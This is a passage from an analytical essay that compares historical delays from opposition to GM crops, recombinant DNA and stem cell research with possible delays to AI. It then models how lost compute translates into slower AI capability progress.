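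The four years of review and the first twenty months of the court order add up to about six of the 25 years after the first publication. Some of the review would have been sensible for any new food, so six years overstates the avoidable delay in those two periods. But it also excludes any delay that regulation caused before 2017. Regulators assess each inserted piece of DNA separately, so changing candidates meant repeating expensive tests. Potrykus argued in *Nature* in 2010 that special rules for genetic engineering were the reason a plant ready in the laboratory by 1999 had still not reached farmers.

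The best-known estimate of the harm is much larger than this timeline would suggest. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over the previous decade. They also modelled a government that can approve the rice now or wait for more information, and found that waiting would make sense only if approval seemed to cost at least $199 million a year. They treated this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

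The calculation assumes that Golden Rice had been available since the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, disputed this in 2016. They found little evidence that activists were to blame, because the rice had not yet succeeded in test plots and nobody had applied for permission to sell it in the Philippines. This is a strong objection for the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman studied, because a government can't delay a crop by refusing to approve it before there is a version worth planting. The objection is weaker after 2017, when the developers had a usable plant and first the review and then the court held it up. That was the clearest delay from opposition, and it happened after both sides had published their arguments.

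The court order also covered an insect-resistant eggplant from a public university, but it did not end GM rice in the Philippines. By June 2026, another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, had been approved for propagation despite MASIPAG's objections, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

### New rules for gene editing

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding anything from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the 2001 GM law, which predated the main editing techniques. The ruling made the law poorly targeted, because some edits are identical to natural mutations and no laboratory test can tell them apart, yet only the edited plant needed full GM approval.

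The European Commission proposed a change in 2023. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 4 December 2025, and the EU adopted the new rules on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, they will apply from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court's ruling. Researchers kept working in the meantime. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), by Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering, counts about 100 trials of gene-edited plants in Europe, including Britain, since 2016. But for European farmers, the ruling and the slow response to it will have delayed easier access to these plants by a decade.

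The European Parliament and Council's new law, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), creates two categories. Category 1 plants could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and they are exempt from the GM rules. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under those rules, and member countries may still ban farmers from growing them. Plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law. The legislators saw no sign that its requirements for those plants needed changing.

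Plants edited to tolerate a herbicide can't enter category 1, however small the edit, because growing them can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The law also excludes plants edited to produce a known insecticide, which might harm bees and other pollinators. Both exclusions address specific harms, and they cover the two kinds of trait that spread across the Americas while Europe was blocking GM crops in general.

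### How far the delay reached, and how long it lasted

Europe's rules outlasted much of the fear behind them. Ichim reports that the share of Europeans who supported developing GM food fell from 50 percent in 1996 to 26 percent in 2010. The share worried about GM ingredients then fell from 66 percent in 2010 to 27 percent in 2019, although the surveys gave respondents different lists of risks. Field trials almost disappeared over the same period. By then the approval system was in place, many countries had opted out and companies had moved their projects, so the obstruction could continue without widespread public worry.

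Most of the measurable effects were regional. According to UNCTAD, the United States argued at the World Trade Organization that Europe's moratorium had also led some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. This was one side's claim in a trade dispute, but countries that export food to Europe have a reason to avoid crops that Europeans reject. Any worldwide effect was probably on the kinds of crops developers pursued, since the total area planted with GM crops kept growing.

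The delay also poorly matched people's fears. Some people disliked the idea of large companies selling herbicide-tolerant crops, but those crops spread across much of the Americas and were imported into Europe as feed. Meanwhile, Europe lost most of its publicly funded trials and a blight-resistant potato, and a Philippine court stopped a public institute's genetically modified rice.

The European record gives Grace's argument good evidence that dislike can hold a technology back for decades where its opponents influence the law and the market. It is much weaker evidence of a worldwide slowdown, because developers could still sell their most profitable crops elsewhere.

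## Restrictions on biological research, blunt and precise

European opposition to GM crops mainly affected what farmers could plant and what companies could sell. Governments, and sometimes scientists themselves, have also restricted biological research. Grace lists several of these restrictions as evidence that people often slow valuable technologies over safety or ethics. She also claims that people can do this without understanding the technology, but only some of the restrictions test that claim, because experts designed several of the best-known ones.

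### A pause that scientists chose

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 a group published a letter asking colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, one kind produced self-copying pieces of DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

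The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists who met there replaced most of the pause with precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. These ranked laboratory precautions from P1, the lightest, to P4, the strictest, and called for strains of bacteria that were unlikely to spread to people. After the NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978, anyone who wanted special precautions had to show why they were necessary, according to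 *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

Some scientists had expected the precautions to slow research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety measures would "increase the time required to reach our ultimate goal", by which he meant controlling cancer. He may have been right, but the strictest limits lasted only a few years, and most applied to particular experiments. They were also written by leading experts in the work. Asilomar is good evidence that a field can pause part of its own research and start again, but it is almost no evidence about obstruction by people who don't understand the research.

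### A city council and its universities

Laypeople joined the dispute in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That June, a local weekly ran a cover story about biohazards at Harvard, and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He was unfamiliar with molecular biology, but he had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the region's biotechnology industry, describes how Vellucci turned a question of research policy into one of public health. At the hearings he talked about chemicals in the sewers and dead fish in the river, and asked whether such work belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities.

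On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by another three. According to *Current Opinion*, an article from the time by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, but Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay to genetic research at Harvard and MIT at seven months.

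The council also asked a board of residents to study the matter. Its seven members included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had experience of biological research, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. They then agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

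The council passed almost all of their recommendations into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money. P3 laboratories had to use bacteria that met a higher standard of biological containment. Institutions had to test whether their altered organisms resisted common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any survived in the guts of laboratory workers. The ordinance banned P4 experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories.

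Crude opposition from a frightened public led to a fairly well-targeted rule, because the council gave a few residents several months to learn about the subject before it decided.

The ordinance still hindered research. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the provost that it blocked work the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or further away until their own laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that the rules would delay him, took some pivotal gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. The city's health commissioner acknowledged that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" compared with colleagues elsewhere. But he was not very sympathetic, and thought that if no organism was safe enough for an experiment, scientists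 had a reason to create one.

Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and Scheffler argues that local rules like the one in Cambridge helped to create it. The best evidence is how the companies behaved. When Biogen looked for an American laboratory site in 1980, one of its investors warned about the Cambridge rules, and the company considered several nearby cities. Its finance chief came to prefer Cambridge because the fight there was over, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities". A company lawyer told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that dealing with Cambridge offered "a degree of predictability". The city had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and Biogen pointed out the mistake and worked with officials to restore them. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but fought a proposal to review its permit every year, because the city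 could then have shut a building on which the company was about to spend millions of dollars.

In late 1980 the Genetics Institute, another start-up, planned a laboratory in Somerville, which borders Cambridge and had no rules for such laboratories. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the city seemed ready to consider a complete ban. The company then turned to Boston, where hundreds of people attended hearings and the council wrote an ordinance much like Cambridge's. In 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

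Both companies preferred a settled rule to continuing debate, much as Porter and van der Linde would have predicted. That preference does not show that the ordinance made biotechnology grow faster. Somerville was a risky place to build partly because fear of recombinant DNA had already spread there, so the Cambridge ordinance solved a problem that opposition to the research had helped to cause. Biogen's scientific advisers also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, which practically required a site in Cambridge whatever its rules were. The Californian industry grew rapidly in towns with lenient rules or none. Genentech chose an industrial area of South San Francisco because it worried about public demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville.

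On this evidence, the ordinance mostly did no harm. It gave Cambridge an advantage over its more nervous neighbours. The moratorium that preceded it had delayed some experiments at two universities by about seven months.

### Paying for stem cells

A funding rule that many scientists opposed provides better measurements. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated human ones in 1998, and many Americans objected on moral grounds because the method destroyed embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to existing cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves), to avoid paying for the destruction of more embryos. States, companies and private donors could still pay for new lines. Many researchers wanted new lines because most of the old ones had grown alongside mouse cells that contaminated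 them, making them less useful for treating patients.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the policy affected American research. They counted the yearly citations to 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from later American and foreign papers. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that had also emerged in 1998 but faced no new restriction. They used the trend in RNA interference to estimate how American stem cell research would have fared against foreign research without the policy.

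American research building on the stem cell papers fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level. The gap was almost 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. If the expected level was the same every year, American laboratories lost about 2.3 years' worth of this research from 2002 to 2007.

As with medical devices and GM crops, rich and experienced organisations coped best. The top 25 American universities had an average shortfall of about 33 percent, against 46 percent for other American institutions, and they recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its researchers kept this work physically separate from anything federally funded, and some ran two laboratories. Other scientists found partners abroad,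 and papers by American and foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001. State governments also promised money, but the first to fund research projects was New Jersey in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

The policy may not be responsible for the whole shortfall. American output had already fallen behind in 2001. Papers in this field take six months to a year to appear, so much of that year's drop must have started before Bush's announcement. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged researchers. They also measured American output relative to output elsewhere, so a project that moved from Boston to Singapore would widen the shortfall, even though the world would lose only the time the move took.

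Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and found that American scientists had contributed to 34 percent of them. This matched the American share of RNA interference papers and slightly exceeded the share of other stem cell research. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also reports no decline in the American contribution over time.

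These findings can be reconciled. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, but only 42 of their papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so the much busier years up to 2010 could easily have hidden it in the total. The policy probably held back American research for a few years, but the totals showed hardly any trace of this by the end of the decade.

The policy did reduce the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American scientists lost ground in making new cell lines, while countries with permissive laws increased their efforts to make them. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them a real chance to contribute.

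Ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, had stricter limits that often made the research itself illegal. Together they contributed to 11 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 25 percent of those on RNA interference and 27 percent of those on other stem cells. An American scientist with a generous donor could continue, but a German scientist who made a new cell line would have broken the law regardless of who paid. The delay depended more on whether the rule left scientists another way to do the work than on how well politicians understood stem cells.

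### Dangerous pathogens

Anthrax researchers faced new rules at about the same time, but they also had far more money than before. The rules grew out of an incident in 1995, when a man with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post. No law stopped him from having them. Morse, who recounts this history in *Pathogen Security* (2015), co-chaired the committee that responded. Its work led to a 1997 regulation on shipping certain dangerous microbes and toxins, which officials call select agents. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress required laboratories to register any select agents they held and staff to get security clearance before handling them.

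Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for damage in the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola. Both fields had more papers and more researchers after 2002, but each paper cost much more. Anthrax researchers published about 17 papers per million dollars of American funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to 6.

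Research was becoming more expensive in other fields too. For *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the list, papers per million dollars fell from 26 to 17. After adjusting for this, the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 3.7-fold and the cost of an Ebola paper about 1.5-fold. Even these figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research involved, and animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. And when a government suddenly spends much more on a small field, it may fund some less productive projects.

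Researchers' accounts still make it hard to believe that the rules had no effect. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist interviewed in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, had needed about a month to get into a top-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory used for training. Her team had spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Some of the delay came from additional Army rules. Other scientists told Dias's team that paperwork had doubled the time their projects took. A few prominent researchers publicly left the field, and Dias and colleagues found higher turnover among people who published on select agents.

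The government was making the research harder while paying for much more of it, and the money had the larger effect, so the number of papers alone would not have revealed any harm from the rules. Without the rules, the same money would probably have produced more. A booming field can therefore still be well behind where it would have been, which matters for AI because investment in it has grown so quickly.

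It is hard to tell whether the rules prevented an attack. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. But people with some microbiological training can collect many of the listed organisms from nature. Investigators also traced the 2001 anthrax spores to a federal laboratory, so keeping outsiders away from the agents would not have been enough. For years the government applied the same controls to every listed agent, whether or not the agent would make a good weapon. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous agents, and a federal panel chose 13.

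Even a precise list can go out of date. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the rules cover only whole genomes and leave out shorter pieces of genetic material that could also be dangerous.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such experiments give a microbe a new ability, such as spreading more easily. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that the pause had at first stopped 21 projects and that the agency later exempted ten. The original definition had evidently covered research that officials wanted to continue. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written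 a replacement policy. He also ended federal support for such research in countries of concern, including China. Neither pause directly banned privately funded work.

### Vaccine trials and edited embryos

Grace gives two other biological examples that seem to show much longer delays. She writes that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. These bacteria cause sore throats and can lead to rheumatic fever, which damages the heart. The FDA had reason to be cautious, because several children in a 1960s trial had developed rheumatic fever after receiving an experimental vaccine. But its rule banned the bacteria and anything made from them from a whole class of products, including vaccines quite unlike the one in that trial.

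It is hard to tell from the dates alone how long the ban delayed a vaccine. The FDA let researchers test a newer vaccine on volunteers shortly before it dropped the rule, so the ban was slightly less absolute than Grace's summary implies. Fifteen years after the rule ended, there was still no vaccine on the market. The science is difficult, and most of the people who die of the disease live in poor countries, which makes a vaccine less profitable. As with Golden Rice, regulation probably delayed the vaccine by years, but it wasn't the only cause.

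Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace notes that many countries barely pursue the technology, although it could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to avoid it. She takes such cases as a sign that very different cultures can become similarly cautious without a treaty.

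This is probably her best example of restraint across borders, but ignorance explains only part of it. *Trust in Science* describes how scientists who understood CRISPR held informal discussions, published a call for a ban on certain uses and then organised a conference, much as their predecessors had done before Asilomar. Public revulsion made legal limits easier to pass and keep. There was also little incentive to abandon restraint, because an edited embryo would take about twenty years to become a working adult, and parents who carry a genetic disease can often avoid passing it on by screening embryos instead.

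### How far the comparison reaches AI

Most differences between biology and AI make AI harder to slow by the same methods. The main exception is that the largest AI projects need enormous buildings and a lot of electricity.

The US government could restrict stem cell and gain-of-function research by refusing to pay for it. A similar refusal would do little to frontier AI developers, who rely mainly on investors and customers. But if opponents frightened off private investors, the developers would struggle to replace the money. The $50 million that Harvard raised from donors would not pay for developing one leading AI system. Furman and colleagues caution that replacing lost funding this way may work only in small fields.

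Regulators also have more power over products that need approval before sale. A company can't sell a vaccine, or a GM seed in Europe, until officials approve it, so officials can block it by not deciding. An American AI developer doesn't need approval to release a new model. Its opponents have to get a new law passed or win a lawsuit or a dispute over a building permit, and the developer can keep selling its existing models while they try.

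AI products also reach customers sooner. According to Scheffler, many early biotechnology companies were a decade or more away from having anything to sell, so investors judged them by their research. An AI company can sell a model soon after training it and spend the revenue on the next one. A few months' delay therefore costs an AI company more than it cost those companies, so it has a stronger reason to get around the obstacle and more money to do so.

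Before 2001 only a handful of laboratories worked on human embryonic stem cells, and a university that waited a few years lost prestige but not a large market. The leading AI companies compete with one another and with foreign rivals, so they are less likely to wait for a moratorium to end. Competition also makes it more likely that if one company can't do the work, another will. Competition helps much less if an obstacle affects all the companies at once, as a shortage of chips or electricity might.

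Moral revulsion was effective against heritable genome editing partly because scientists shared it and few parents wanted the procedure. But people can dislike AI and still use it at work. Revulsion toward AI would have more effect if it spread to the engineers who build the systems.

Moving abroad is both easier and harder for AI developers than it was for biologists. Gilbert had to travel to England to do his experiments, while a developer only has to copy software. But the software needs chips to run on, so a developer with no spare computing capacity abroad might have to wait for a new data center.

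## How lost computing power turns into lost time

When an obstacle leaves a developer with less computing power than it planned, the length of the delay depends on how fast its computing power is growing. If its computing power doubles every month, losing half delays the developer by one month, because the remaining half doubles in that time. If its computing power doubles every ten years, the same loss delays it by ten years.

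More generally, suppose compute grows by a factor *G* each year and a fraction *f* of it goes missing. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, has to grow back to what the total would have been, so

delay in years = −ln(1 − *f*) / ln(*G*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute triples every year, losing 1 percent of it costs about 3 days, losing 10 percent costs about five weeks, and losing half costs about 7.6 months. Even losing 90 percent costs only about two years.

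The right value of *G* depends on which compute one counts. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, while the compute behind individual frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. The delays for both rates, and for a round figure between them, are:

| Compute missing | *G* = 2.2 | *G* = 3 | *G* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 days | 3 days | 2 days |
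| 10 percent | 7 weeks | 5 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| 50 percent | 10.5 months | 7.6 months | 5.2 months |

When growth is faster, a given loss of compute causes less delay. An opponent who blocks a tenth of the compute causes about half as much delay at the fastest of these rates as at the slowest.

Only compute that the developer can't replace counts toward *f*. Suppose *G* is 3 and a developer loses half its compute, then rents back half of what it lost. It is now missing a quarter of its original compute, and the delay falls from 7.6 months to 3.1. The share of the delay it recovers, *r* in the earlier notation, is almost 0.6.

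A developer can also protect its research by serving fewer customers. Epoch AI pointed out that even if a company's total compute grew more slowly, it could keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Customers would then face higher prices or slower service, and an obstacle to data centres would slow the spread of AI more than progress at the frontier.

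### Delays that fade and delays that widen

The formula gives a constant delay if the same fraction of compute stays missing, but the delay from a single blocked building shrinks as the developer adds chips elsewhere. Suppose a developer plans to have 100,000 chips this year and 300,000 next year, and it loses a site with 10,000. This year it is missing 10 percent and is five weeks behind. If everything else goes to plan, next year it is missing 3.3 percent and is 11 days behind.

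Slower growth in compute causes a delay that widens for as long as growth stays slow. If compute doubles each year instead of tripling, the amount that would have been available in one year arrives 7 months late. The amount due in three years arrives 21 months late, and the amount due in five years arrives almost three years late.

A small obstacle that recurs with every new project could therefore cause a longer delay than one major cancellation. If compute triples every year, a tenfold increase takes about 25 months. If permit fights added three months to each tenfold increase, developers would be three months behind after the first, six months after the second, and so on.

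Growth may slow in this way even without political opposition. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Companies could once rent the chips they needed almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre with its power supply takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. On these figures, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the existing trend implies. But the waits can be much shorter when a company is in a hurry. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

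### From slower compute to slower AI

The arithmetic so far covers only the delay in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI capabilities would arrive as a result.

They measured capability by the task time horizon, a statistic from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI agents a set of software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds and GPT-5's at around three hours, though GPT-5 itself may take more or less time than that on such a task. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

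The model has two equations. One connects the time horizon, *Y*, to the compute that developers use for training, *C*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *A* stands for the quality of the algorithms. If a better method gets the same result from half the compute, *A* doubles. *F* is whatever function turns the product of the two into a time horizon. The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

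The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", *E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that *A*'s percentage growth rate is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. Each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, developers have to keep increasing *E*. After some months of adjustment, *A*'s logarithmic growth rate settles at λ/β times that of *E*.

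Compute therefore contributes twice, by allowing larger training runs and by running the experiments that improve the algorithms. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rates of both *C* and *A*. The growth rate of the time horizon also halves if *F* is a power law, meaning that every doubling of *A* × *C* multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues inferred a power law because compute and the time horizon had both grown steadily for years, which would not fit the model if the multiplier changed. If compute grew half as fast, a horizon that used to double every seven months would double every fourteen.

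This model also supports applying the delay formula to capabilities. If everything that drives progress depends on compute, and compute is five weeks behind schedule, then algorithms and time horizons eventually fall five weeks behind too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ greatly in training compute but use nearly the same methods, so *A* is roughly constant. If *F* is a power law, plotting the time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. They estimated most of their 30 data points from scores on other tests. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after they gave each combination of family and test its own starting level. This rose to 95 percent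 when they corrected for the largest Llama models having too little training text for their size. They estimate that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the methods stay the same.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the line flattens slightly at the top, and the researchers did not consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only *F*. It held algorithms constant, so it could not show whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute, which is the more disputed part of the model.

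Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in the press. In these plans, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown would delay the point at which agents complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. It would delay 80 percent reliability on the same tasks by seven years. That delay is longer because agents reach 80 percent reliability later than 50 percent, so more of the progress has to happen after growth has slowed. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer still, rising from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability.

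These delays come from a company's spending plans, so they are not estimates of what opposition could achieve. Opposition would cause similar delays only if it slowed the growth of compute for many years.

The trend that the model started from has also changed. METR's updated figures, in *METR Time Horizons*, show the horizons of recent models doubling about every 3.5 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If time horizons started growing twice as fast but compute did not, either each increase in compute now has a larger effect or something else is also driving progress.

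The same proportional slowdown also causes a shorter delay when growth is faster. Going from three-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of work, takes 5.7 doublings, which is 40 months at the old pace and 20 at the new one. Halving the growth rate would double either time, adding 40 months to the first and 20 to the second.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Whitfill and colleagues assumed, partly to keep the mathematics simple, that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. In another version they tried, where researchers matter too, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, so compute still accounted for most of the growth.

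If algorithms improved at the same pace whatever happened to compute, losing compute would delay progress much less. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better algorithms were worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, although their 95 percent range runs from about 2 to 37. With their central estimate and compute that triples every year, halving compute growth would slow overall progress by only about a quarter. Permanently losing half of the compute would delay progress by 3.5 months instead of 7.6.

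Some supporters of data centre moratoria expect much progress to continue without new data centres. An agent's abilities depend partly on the software that lets it use tools, the instructions it receives and the tests that check its work. Developers can improve all of these with short programs and text files. For example, if an agent succeeds at half its tasks and a reliable test can recognise a success, a second, independent try raises the success rate to three quarters and at most doubles the running cost. Such improvements still use some compute, and the easiest ones may run out soon. A moratorium would slow them much less than it would slow the training of larger models.

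OpenAI's records also show its models becoming more capable while pretraining, a major use of compute, brought little improvement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, so lower is better. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

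Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not capture this stage. But reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, so the record doesn't show that OpenAI could have made the same progress with fewer chips.

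Many algorithmic improvements bring large gains only at large scale, as the study of the switch from LSTMs to transformers found. This is the main argument against expecting algorithms to make up for missing compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2025, then trains another in 2026 with three times as much compute and better methods. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken ten times the 2025 compute, so the new methods seem to save a factor of about 3.3. If the company removed the effect of scale by testing the new methods with the 2025 amount of compute, they might match what the old methods could do with 2.5 times as much. The saving would then be 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold, so most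 of it remains.

The correction would be much larger if a method's value had grown over a thousandfold increase in compute, as it can in studies that cover many years. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their gains every few months, so their estimates contain little of this effect. He wants them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right. His argument covers only how much a new method is worth at a given scale. Researchers still need compute to find the method, and Whitfill and colleagues' second equation includes that dependence.

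Estimates of algorithmic progress often include gains from better data, which complicates the question further. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public training text, from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Some data work, such as collecting more text, may need less compute than testing new model designs, which would make overall progress less dependent on compute than the model implies. However, the experiment used tiny training runs, where designs that help at large scale would show little benefit, so it probably understates their contribution.

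OpenAI's recent pretraining results could be evidence that AI progress can speed up without a matching increase in compute. In their METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the growth of OpenAI's compute did not speed up nearly as much, better methods probably explain a large part of the change.

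The jump may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that arrived around the time of the jump as two years of research paying off all at once. gw thinks the company fixed its pretraining problems, then applied the improvements it had saved up, using compute that was already available. If so, the jump is little evidence of how fast methods can improve when compute is scarce, because OpenAI had plenty of saved-up improvements and compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suggests that the shape of the curve may be a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

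The compute assumption could fail most seriously if AI systems take over the research. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly excluded a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without much more hardware. METR's *Notes* list a July 2026 piece in which Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a newer model of AI speeding up AI research and ask whether the process could sustain itself. If it could, the supply of research labour would grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year, and slower growth in compute would matter less. Limits on compute would still have some effect, because the AI systems doing the research would need chips that experiments and customers also need.

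Losing 10 percent of compute delays progress by five weeks if algorithmic progress depends fully on compute, and by a little over two weeks if it doesn't depend on compute at all. This dispute matters much more for a long freeze. If compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress didn't depend on it, overall progress would continue at slightly more than half its former pace. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would slow down further every year. If about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, which seems a reasonable middle guess, overall progress would continue at roughly a quarter of its former pace during a freeze.

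### What a one-year ban in one state would cost

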